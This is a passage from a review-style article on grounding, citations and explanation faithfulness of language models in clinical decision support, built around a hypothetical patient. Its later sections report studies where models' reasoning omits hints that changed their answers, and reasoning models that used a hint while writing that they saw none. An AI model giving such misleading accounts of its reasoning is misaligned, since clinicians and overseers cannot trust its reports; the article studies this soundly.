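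Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls by type. For claude-opus-5, 347 were unsupported additions like these. In 40 cases the claim was stronger than the quotation, for example by turning "should" into "must". In nine it covered a wider group of patients than the quotation did, and in five it presented an association as a cause. The mistake about Mr K.'s metformin is the same type as those nine, because it extends advice to a patient it excludes. Such mistakes were rare, but a count of unsupported details doesn't reflect how much harm each could do.

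A statement can be fully supported by its quotation and still mislead, because the judge did not see the rest of the guideline and could not check it for exceptions. For example, a quotation could fully support "Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes", but the statement could still mislead Mr K.'s doctor if the guideline makes an exception for patients like him.

### Authority, date and fit

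Zhang and colleagues chose the guidelines for their models, but a system that searches PubMed has to select reliable sources itself. Under MedCite's scoring, an old case report counts as much as a current guideline if both contain the claim. The age of sources was a particular problem when GPT-4o cited from memory, because all its references were from before 2018.

Even a recent source may have been retracted. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT about claims from retracted articles. It answered that the claim was likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and called the claim false only 1% of the time. A developer can check references against a list of retracted articles, which is more reliable than asking the model.

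OpenEvidence has announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates the quality of the published evidence behind each answer. A rating would help a doctor who has no time to judge each study, provided she can see the basis for the rating. A large, well-run trial deserves a high grade, but if it excluded people with an eGFR below 30, it provides little evidence about Mr K.

To check whether a recommendation applies, the doctor needs to see its conditions next to the patient's values and their dates. His eGFR of 28 is from March. If a new test gives 38, the first invented recommendation no longer rules metformin out. The second still does not cover him because he no longer takes the drug, so the correct answer would be that the guideline does not address his case. Zhang and colleagues instructed their models to say when they found no guidance, but nearly all the questions had an answer in the text,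 so the results do not show how reliably the models would follow that instruction.

### Whether readers check the citations

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, cites the company's claim that over 40% of American physicians consult its service daily. This figure does not measure how often they open a reference.

Independent evidence on the quality of OpenEvidence's answers is also disputed. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, describes an argument between the company and researchers who stand by the results of a study they published in June 2026. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general-purpose models. None of the preprint's authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

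*How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* tracked people's eyes as they read chatbot answers with four source layouts. With plain links, 12 of 23 participants wanted to see a source's title and institution before clicking. When the sources appeared in a separate panel, 10 of 23 wanted to know which source supported which claim. Several suspected that the chatbot had made up a sentence if they could not match it to a source. The findings suggest that readers want to judge a source without leaving the answer. One participant wanted to know whether a source was a financial regulator or a blog, so the findings may not apply to doctors.

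Research on trust gives conflicting results. The eye-tracking study cites earlier work in which the mere presence of citations increased trust, and a recent experiment in which showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers often treat a citation as proof. They also cite a randomised evaluation by Carl and colleagues (2025), conducted among clinicians who treat urological cancers, on source attribution as a way to increase trust.

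More trust is a benefit only if it goes mainly to correct answers. If 90 of 100 answers are right, doctors might accept 54 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones without citations, and 72 and 6 with them. A survey would show a clear rise in trust, but the number of patients treated on the basis of a wrong answer would have doubled. To find out whether citations protect patients, researchers have to include wrong answers, such as the one about Mr K.'s metformin, that have genuine, relevant citations, and count how many doctors accept them.

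## Diagnoses and risk predictions

Quoting "Breathless on stairs" from Mr K.'s note cannot confirm an estimate that he has a 70% chance of heart failure, because the symptom fits several other diagnoses. He could have failing kidneys, which can overload the body with fluid and often cause anaemia, both of which make people breathless. He could also have lung disease, or narrowed heart arteries, which sometimes cause breathlessness on exertion without chest pain.

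His doctor therefore needs to see the argument from the findings to heart failure, alongside the alternatives. A finding supports heart failure only if it is more common in people with heart failure than in people with the other conditions. Breathlessness on stairs is common in all these conditions. Breathlessness that wakes him at night would be stronger evidence, but the note doesn't mention it, possibly because nobody asked.

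She also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is, because the BNP result may not settle the question. Poor kidney function raises BNP too. Suppose that, among patients like Mr K., 90% of those with heart failure have a raised BNP, and so do 40% of those without it. If 70% was the right starting point and his BNP is raised, the probability of heart failure becomes

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 84%.

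If the correct starting estimate was 30%, the same result raises it only to 49%. A bad first estimate can therefore mislead her even after the lab result comes back.

Diagnoses are also hard to check, because checking one takes much the same reasoning as making it. By contrast, a radiologist can check a region that software has marked on a mammogram by looking at it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) suggests that this difference may be why language models have helped doctors less than detection software has. In one randomised trial it reviews, 50 doctors working through written cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People also tend to defer to software more as its output gets harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026).

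### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 American clinicians, including 25 nurses and three doctors, to compare four kinds of explanation. The researchers had trained a model to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, based on their admission notes. Each participant saw one example of each kind of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention, three similar past patients, and a rationale from GPT-4 that gave three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against.

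| Explanation | Ranked first by | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rationale | 15 | Easiest to understand; 18 participants said it raised their confidence |
| LIME highlights | 12 | 14 said the words matched their own thinking |
| Similar patients | Few | Did more for trust than either kind of highlight, but least wanted in practice |
| Attention highlights | Nobody | 21 said the words had little to do with the outcome |

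The attention highlights included words such as "of" and "with". One participant thought highlights suit urgent work because they save time, and a rationale gives more depth when there is time to read it. Others wanted the rationales to include confidence levels or cite treatment protocols.

As in SHIELD, the predictions and explanations came from different models. UmlsBERT, a smaller model, predicted the outcome, and GPT-4 then argued for and against it from the same note. The participants' approval therefore shows only that the rationales were plausible. The survey also cannot show which explanation would help a clinician catch a wrong prediction, because the researchers had screened the examples for obviously wrong or irrelevant content and nobody had to make a decision with them.

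The prediction model was weak in a way that a clinician could not have learned from an explanation of one patient's prediction, however good. It was right about 88% of the time, but roughly 90% of the patients in the test data survived, so a program that always predicted survival would have been right slightly more often. The model had still learned something, because its macro-F1, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight, was 66%, compared with about 47% for that program.

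### Similar past patients

To find similar patients, Hou and Wang searched past admission notes by meaning, much as RAG systems search guidelines. Software then marked medical terms in orange if they appeared in both notes and in blue if they didn't. Seven participants thought the method would help with clinical work such as diagnosis or treatment planning. The method resembles how doctors use their own experience, which may explain its effect on trust.

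But the system retrieved only past patients who had the outcome that the model predicted. If the model predicted heart failure for Mr K., such a system would show his doctor three past patients with heart failure, even if only 6 of the 20 most similar patients had it. She would not see that the other 14 did not have the disease.

A fairer display would show the closest patients whatever their diagnosis. If six in 20 had the predicted diagnosis, the clinician would have a rough probability to compare with the model's 70%, and the other 14 would suggest alternatives, such as anaemia, that she could test for. This display would take longer to read, and the clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed already doubted that seeing similar patients would help with urgent decisions.

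Some matches may also be superficial. Two notes can match closely because both mention metformin and a father's heart attack, even though only one of the patients is breathless. Fourteen of Hou and Wang's participants thought these explanations needed improvement, and some wanted closer matches on the patient's main complaint. The researchers had little training data because few datasets record which patients doctors consider similar.

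### Single diagnoses, lists and step-by-step reasons

Preferences do not show whether an explanation improves decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations do so with 101 American radiologists. All of them diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group of 24 worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

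| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over the control group, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the control group. It beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of them work, adds in a press release that short answers and lists without elaboration can encourage misplaced confidence.

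The table does not support that claim about short answers. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely when the model gave a single diagnosis as when it gave full reasoning, so the 7.2-point advantage can hardly come from catching more errors.

### Whether the format caused the gain

Part of the advantage is probably due to GPT-4 being right more often when the prompt asked it to reason in steps. If the radiologists in all three groups had accepted 90% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses and got every other case wrong, they would have scored 72% with step-by-step reasoning, 67.5% with a single diagnosis and 58.5% with a list, counting only the list's first entry. Step-by-step reasoning would have led the other two formats by 4.5 and 13.5 points even though the format had no effect on anybody's judgement.

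The wrong advice also came from different cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis, and seven with a list, again counting the first entry as its answer. In three of those seven, the right diagnosis was second on the list. A wrong diagnosis ranked just above the right one may be harder to reject than one that is far off, so the 63–80% for lists and the 30% for reasoning do not measure the same thing.

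Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still had higher odds of a correct answer, about 1.7 times those of radiologists who saw a single diagnosis and 2.8 times those of the list group. This is the best evidence for the format, but the data behind the adjustment had gaps. With step-by-step reasoning, for instance, GPT-4 never gave a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, so the analysis could not compare that combination across formats.

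Spitzer and colleagues also restricted the comparison to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases the control group scored 77.6%, the single-diagnosis group 89.6%, the list group 95.8% and the reasoning group 94.0%. The advantage of reasoning over lists disappeared, and the researchers found no significant effect from the reasoning. They note that the restriction removes the cases on which advice made the largest difference. The scores are also near the ceiling, and the percentages could come from as few as eight cases. The comparison is too small to rule out an effect of format, but it does not confirm one.

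The results adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics are hard to use. The article gives the same difference, 7.0 points, for two separate comparisons, so at least one seems to be mislabelled.

The experiment is still useful to a hospital choosing a prompt, because the hospital will get the advice and the explanation together, and asking for step-by-step reasoning produced the best decisions overall. However, the experiment does not show that the reasoning helps clinicians catch wrong advice. To test that, researchers would have to give every group the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and vary only the explanation. The radiologists in every group also did worse than GPT-4 alone, so none of the explanations let them combine their own judgement with the model's well enough to beat it.

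The results also don't rule out lists for Mr K. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, and those helped by a language model drew up more comprehensive lists of possible diagnoses than those with only search engines and standard references. While the BNP result is pending, Mr K's doctor needs a complete list because she has to decide which tests to order. However, Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. FDA's guidance exempts software more readily if it lists options than if it gives one answer, so developers in the United States have a legal reason to choose lists, the format that did worst in the Spitzer experiment.

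### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians can over-rely on AI suggestions whether or not they come with explanations. The clearest early evidence, described by Sánchez, is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast cancer risk. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

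| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop may be smaller in practice, because the readings had no consequences for patients and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use. Still, the experiment shows that a suggestion without an explanation can sway even very experienced readers.

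A bare probability can do the same. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology trainees on 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with a percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation. The ten junior trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time when the percentage was about right, but only 45.3% of the time when it was off by 33 to 80 points. The ten senior trainees hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Every trainee saw a percentage with every report, so the study can't show how much correct figures helped and how much wrong ones harmed. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about showing a lone "70%" to a junior doctor looking after Mr K.

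A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not always mean over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates over-reliance from mistakes doctors would have made anyway by comparing consultations with visible and hidden advice. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions but did not show them to the doctor.

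When doctors could see the assistant, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of them (56.9%). When it was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor made the same error in 19 (40.4%). Most of the apparent deference may therefore have been coincidence. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), so the study is compatible with no over-reliance and with a great deal of it. Spitzer and colleagues did not report how often their control group reached GPT-4's wrong diagnoses on its own, so their 63–80% figure for lists has no baseline.

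Overall, the assistant helped. After adjustment, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably smaller. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant appeared to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and to lower it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because the researchers defined hard cases as those on which the unassisted doctors had done badly. They treat the finding as a hypothesis. If it holds up, an assistant might help most when a doctor consults it about a puzzling patient, and might do some harm when it comments on every patient.

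### Whether reasons make wrong advice more persuasive

Explanations seem to make clinicians more likely to agree with advice in general. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that three doctors agreed with diagnoses more often after reading a language model's explanations, although 5% to 30% of the outputs contained potential errors. Newer experiments have tested correct and incorrect advice separately.

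One of them, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, asked family doctors and lay people to diagnose skin conditions from images. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a correct prediction with a written explanation improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%. A wrong prediction lowered it by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with an explanation. The doctors were harder to mislead, and their accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. Explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could matter for Mr K., whose doctor has to decide whether she is sure enough to treat him before the BNP result arrives.

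An experiment with chest scans found a similar effect among radiologists. Lee and colleagues, as described in RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, had ten readers interpret 100 cases, first alone and then with advice from one of two models, one right 76% of the time and the other 27%. Better-argued rationales made readers less likely to reject correct advice, but also multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by 1.71. Expertise in the type of scan roughly halved those odds.

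These results are consistent with explanations working partly by persuasion. Readers need to know the subject to find the weak step in an argument, and without that knowledge they can judge only how well it reads. Subject knowledge may also be why the senior trainees in the breast imaging study resisted wrong figures. But expertise protected the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment much less. Explanations also do not always change behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found two in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow.

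Warning doctors about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not prevent the errors from affecting their reasoning, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the effect because every doctor had taken the course.

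Designers could also change when the doctor sees the advice, but the evidence on timing is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that readers who were confident in their own hypothesis accepted less wrong advice, and RT Medical recommends that radiologists record a diagnosis before they consult the model. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method with the same rule for trainees. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and had little effect afterwards. Early advice might make Mr K.'s doctor think of anaemia, or it might make her consider only heart failure. She could write her own list of possible diagnoses first and then ask the system only for what she has left out, but none of these studies tested this.

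### Tying the argument to the record

A doctor can criticise a rationale more easily if each step starts from something they can look up. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) presents EviGen, a system that predicts an outcome from a patient's full record and attaches a quotation and a score to each reason. Some of the records exceeded 100,000 tokens, too long for anyone to read during an appointment.

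EviGen works in three stages:

1. A trained model selects the evidence. It has a set of learned search patterns, each of which picks up one kind of risk factor, and it switches on only those that fit the patient's record. Each active pattern retrieves the closest passages and diagnosis codes, and the model predicts a probability from them. It then scores each passage by how much it raised or lowered that probability.
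2. A language model writes the rationale from the highest-scoring passages. For every factor it gives a summary, a verbatim quotation with a link to the note, a line of reasoning and the score. It ends with a paragraph on how the factors fit together. Software checks that each quotation is in the note.
3. A smaller language model, trained on rationales with deliberately planted errors, reads each step and flags those that look unreliable.

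The scores come from a method known as Integrated Gradients. Input×Gradient, one of the methods used for medical codes, measures the model's sensitivity only at the actual text. Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivity along a path from an empty baseline **b** to the actual input **x**. In the standard form of the method, passage *i* scores

*a*ᵢ = (**x**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(**b** + *t*(**x** − **b**))/∂**x**ᵢ d*t*

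and the scores of all the parts of the input add up to *f*(**x**) − *f*(**b**), the change in the output that the text as a whole produced. A score can be negative, so the method can show evidence against a prediction.

In the researchers' example, EviGen gives a young boy an 84% probability of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It quotes a note that his brother, father and sister have the condition (+0.36) and another that he was born at 32 weeks (+0.28). The rationale also includes a statement, generated by the language model, that very early birth affects the development of the brain's white matter. The +0.28 score applies to the note about his birth and does not show that the predicting model used any such medical reasoning.

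For Mr K., the highest score might well go to "?early heart failure". The system's main evidence would then be his doctor's own suspicion. She could notice this immediately from the quotation, but a rationale that mentioned only "clinical features suggestive of heart failure" would hide it. The same problem can inflate a system's measured accuracy, and Li, Burre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search exhaustively for early mentions of the target conditions in their patients' notes.

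The three predictions tested were death within a year of leaving hospital, and later diagnoses of autism and ADHD in young children. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the system assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. It also gives the share of rationales written by GPT-4o-mini that passed all 22 checks on their quotations and reasoning. The baseline for the rationales is ordinary retrieval, which looks for passages that match a list of known risk factors.

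| Prediction | AUC, EviGen | AUC, best language model without training on the task | Rationales passing every check, EviGen | Rationales passing every check, ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.871 | 0.831 | 64.6% | 32.0% |
| Autism | 0.730 | 0.691 | 68.3% | 55.8% |
| ADHD | 0.704 | 0.615 | 60.8% | 68.7% |

Li, Burre and colleagues call a rationale that passes the checks "faithful", but "grounded" is more accurate, because the checks test whether the quotations are real and the reasoning follows from them. Even with EviGen, roughly a third or more of the rationales failed at least one check. A rationale that passes them all can still support a wrong prediction. For ADHD, the system ranks about three in ten pairs of children in the wrong order.

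EviGen's probabilities for death were well calibrated, differing from the observed death rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 20 to 54 points for the language models without training. Mr K.'s doctor would want this kind of evidence to support a figure of 70%. The five highest-scoring passages alone predicted death almost as well (AUC 0.868) as the full system, so a doctor who reads only those five misses little of the information that was useful for the prediction.

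She may miss a good deal of information that the model did not take into account. EviGen uses notes and diagnosis codes but not laboratory values, which the researchers leave for future work. The fields in its rationale cover only what the record contains, so she could not learn from it alone that the BNP result is pending or that nobody recorded whether Mr K. wakes up breathless. The rationale explains one predicted outcome and does not compare heart failure with anaemia or lung disease.

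Seven medical students gave EviGen's rationales an average rating of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for an ordinary language model's explanation and 2.71 for the scored passages alone. Six of the seven preferred EviGen, though they found the ordinary explanation easier to use. The students could not see the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct. The study therefore did not test the case that worries the researchers, in which a clinician trusts a fluent, well-cited rationale for a wrong prediction. The researchers are now arranging a larger study with licensed clinicians.

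## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose a system estimates that Mr K. probably has heart failure, and its explanation lists his age, his breathlessness and the absence of any known lung disease. But the estimate came almost entirely from the words "?early heart failure" in his note, which are not in the explanation. The reasoning in the explanation may be sound, but it is not faithful because it isn't how the system reached the estimate.

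The patient's doctor can still use the explanation by checking each finding against the record and judging whether together they make heart failure likely, as she would with a colleague's argument. But if she concludes that the system recognises heart failure from symptoms, she may rely on it for another patient whose notes don't mention suspected heart failure, and it may miss the disease.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. This resembles Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", which leaves the conclusion to the user. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. That seems too strong when the doctor can check every step and knows the record well enough to notice what the argument leaves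 out. The claim is right for a hospital deciding which patients to use the system for, or a developer tracing an error. They have to predict answers the system has not given yet, and an argument about one patient helps them do that only if it describes what the system responded to.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and running the model again.

### Planting a hint

Most of this research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023). In the basic demonstration, as described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text that suggested a particular answer shifted the models' answers significantly, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention that text. To repeat the test, a researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards a different answer, and reads the rationale whenever the answer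 switches. If the rationale includes only medical findings, it has left out the hint that changed the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the American medical licensing exam. They added a hint naming a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Rationales that mentioned the hint |
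|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Newer models have since replaced all three. It is also not very surprising that models trained to follow instructions followed such an explicit hint. It matters more to a reader that some rationales did not mention the hint's influence. In about half of the cases, a doctor could have told from Claude's rationale that the answer depended on the hint.

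Medical records contain hints too, such as a diagnosis copied from an old letter or the suspicion in Mr K.'s note. A model might give that suspicion weight because it is clinical evidence or because a doctor wrote it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) describes a design for questions about medical images that could help separate these two reasons. The same finding is inserted in both versions of a question, but one attributes it to a senior radiologist and the other to a medical student.

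A rationale that omits a hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test is also uninformative when a model ignores the hint. When Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, accuracy hardly changed. None of the rationales mentioned the pattern, but it had little influence on the answers.

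Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, may be more likely to disclose the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the study tested only one type of hint. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that used a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

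### Changing Mr K.'s BNP

Suppose the BNP result comes back raised. The system now puts the probability of heart failure at 84% and gives the BNP as its main reason. A developer can test that claim by changing only the BNP result to a normal one and running the system again.

The earlier example assumed a 70% probability before the test, and a raised BNP in 90% of patients with heart failure and 40% of those without. On those figures, a normal result lowers the probability to

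0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%.

The explanation can be faithful even if the system doesn't arrive at exactly 28%, since it may weigh the evidence differently. But if the BNP was its main reason, the estimate should fall substantially.

| New estimate | New rationale | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Cites the normal BNP | The BNP mattered, as the system claimed |
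| About 30% | Still cites a raised BNP | The BNP affected the estimate, but the new rationale misreports it |
| About 84% | Cites the normal BNP and argues that heart failure is still likely | The BNP was probably not the main reason |
| About 84% | Still cites a raised BNP | The new result affected neither the estimate nor the rationale |

One run of each version is not enough, because answers vary between runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that even removing a comma can change them. If the estimate varies between 78% and 88% on the original record, a fall to 79% on the edited record is not evidence that the edit had an effect. The developer must also look for other text that depends on the result, such as a later note beginning "In view of the raised BNP", which would make the edited record contradict itself.

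Deleting the result is a weaker test than changing it, because a model can often reach the same answer from what remains. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its answer with up to five steps, each quoting a few words from the question, then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps, which the researchers take as a sign that models often construct their reasons after choosing an answer.

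But exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer. One question in the study described a baby with recurrent infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. A doctor who used all four clues might well give the same diagnosis with only three, and her explanation citing all four would still be faithful. The researchers accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the passages mattered. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

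Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, instead changed the facts in questions from four medical benchmarks. They reversed a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), swapped "mild" with "severe" or "acute" with "chronic", or altered the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed, as in the table about Mr K. Across eleven models, 72.9% of the edits were not mentioned in the reasoning and did not change the answer.

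In one example, an edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. That is a clear failure, but the 72.9% also includes milder cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the correct answer, so most of the unchanged answers were probably still right. A model may also have assessed a detail as irrelevant without mentioning it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot detect this.

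The rate ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B. It was 51% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning and 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, which was trained for medical reasoning. All eleven models are small enough for a hospital to run itself. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but could not calculate the rate for these models because they had not stored their reasoning.

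### Damaging the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning while leaving the question unchanged. *Lie to Me* describes early work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. For Mr K., a developer could change "the BNP is raised" to "the BNP is normal" in the half-finished rationale and let the system continue. If it still concludes 84%, that sentence probably did not produce the estimate. However, the system may have used the record, where the BNP is still raised.

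Xu and colleagues edited the written reasoning of fourteen models, including by deleting steps, replacing decisive words and removing half of the text. The median change in accuracy across the models was about zero. When nine of the models answered without writing any reasoning, the median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points.

Some researchers call a model's stated reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check a diagnosis, but software should not use it to make decisions such as which cases need a second look.

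These results may not carry over to harder tasks. A model that has memorized the answer to an exam question has little need to reason, but in the radiology experiment GPT-4 was right more often when the prompt asked it to reason in steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical evaluation and recommends extending tests like the one by Afolabi and colleagues from multiple-choice questions to free-text lists of diagnoses.

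### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation describes what a model responds to, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answer in a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They say the usual tests depend on models falling for tricks, which is becoming less common.

A model first answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then sees a second patient who differs in one or two features, such as age or cholesterol, and predicts the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If the observer is right in a share *A*₀ of cases without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is

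(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Three of the seven datasets concerned health: heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The average score across models was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

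This is good evidence that explanations carry useful information, but weaker evidence that models can accurately report their own reasons. The researchers also gave the observers explanations that a different model had written for the same answer. These worked almost as well, scoring 28–33% compared with 30–36% for the models' own. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from having a reasonable explanation, whichever model wrote it. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small but appeared in all five model families.

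The averages also obscure the 5–15% of cases in which the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. For breast cancer, this happened 1.8 times as often when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. The observers were five language models and the cases were short lists of features, so the study does not show whether a doctor could use an explanation to predict how a system would handle another patient's notes.

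Some rationales are too vague to predict anything. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic deciding whether a patient with chest pain needs an urgent heart review. The clinic is waiting for the patient's result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. With a simple points score, staff know that a raised troponin adds one point and takes the patient over the threshold. But when a doctor asks a chatbot what a normal troponin alone would do, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

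The example is invented, but it suggests a test that Mr K.'s doctor could try. Before the BNP result arrives, she could ask the system how a normal result would change its estimate, write down the answer, and, if the result is normal, see whether the estimate changes as predicted. VERDICT's solver gives trial screeners a similar prediction to check when it identifies the condition that would reverse a decision.

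### Scoring explanations

Developers who compare many models want a single number for the quality of their explanations. MedExQA, a set of medical questions, includes several expert-written explanations for each answer. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) report in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* that MedExQA scores a model's explanation by how many words it shares with the experts' versions. They warn that a fluent explanation can still be wrong or irrelevant. For example, "Raised BNP excludes heart failure" shares four of its five words with "Raised BNP supports heart failure" but means the opposite.

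Better software could recognise when two sentences are opposites, but comparing a model's explanation with experts' text would still measure only plausibility, because the experts' text contains no information about the model. The same is true of comparing highlights with the evidence that coders marked. If a system relied on the phrase "?early heart failure", it would score well for producing a textbook paragraph about breathlessness and badly for reporting that it had used the phrase.

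Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, tried to measure both properties. Their plausibility score (*P*) combines similarity to an expert's explanation with consistency across repeated and reworded questions. The faithfulness score (*F*) averages three tests:

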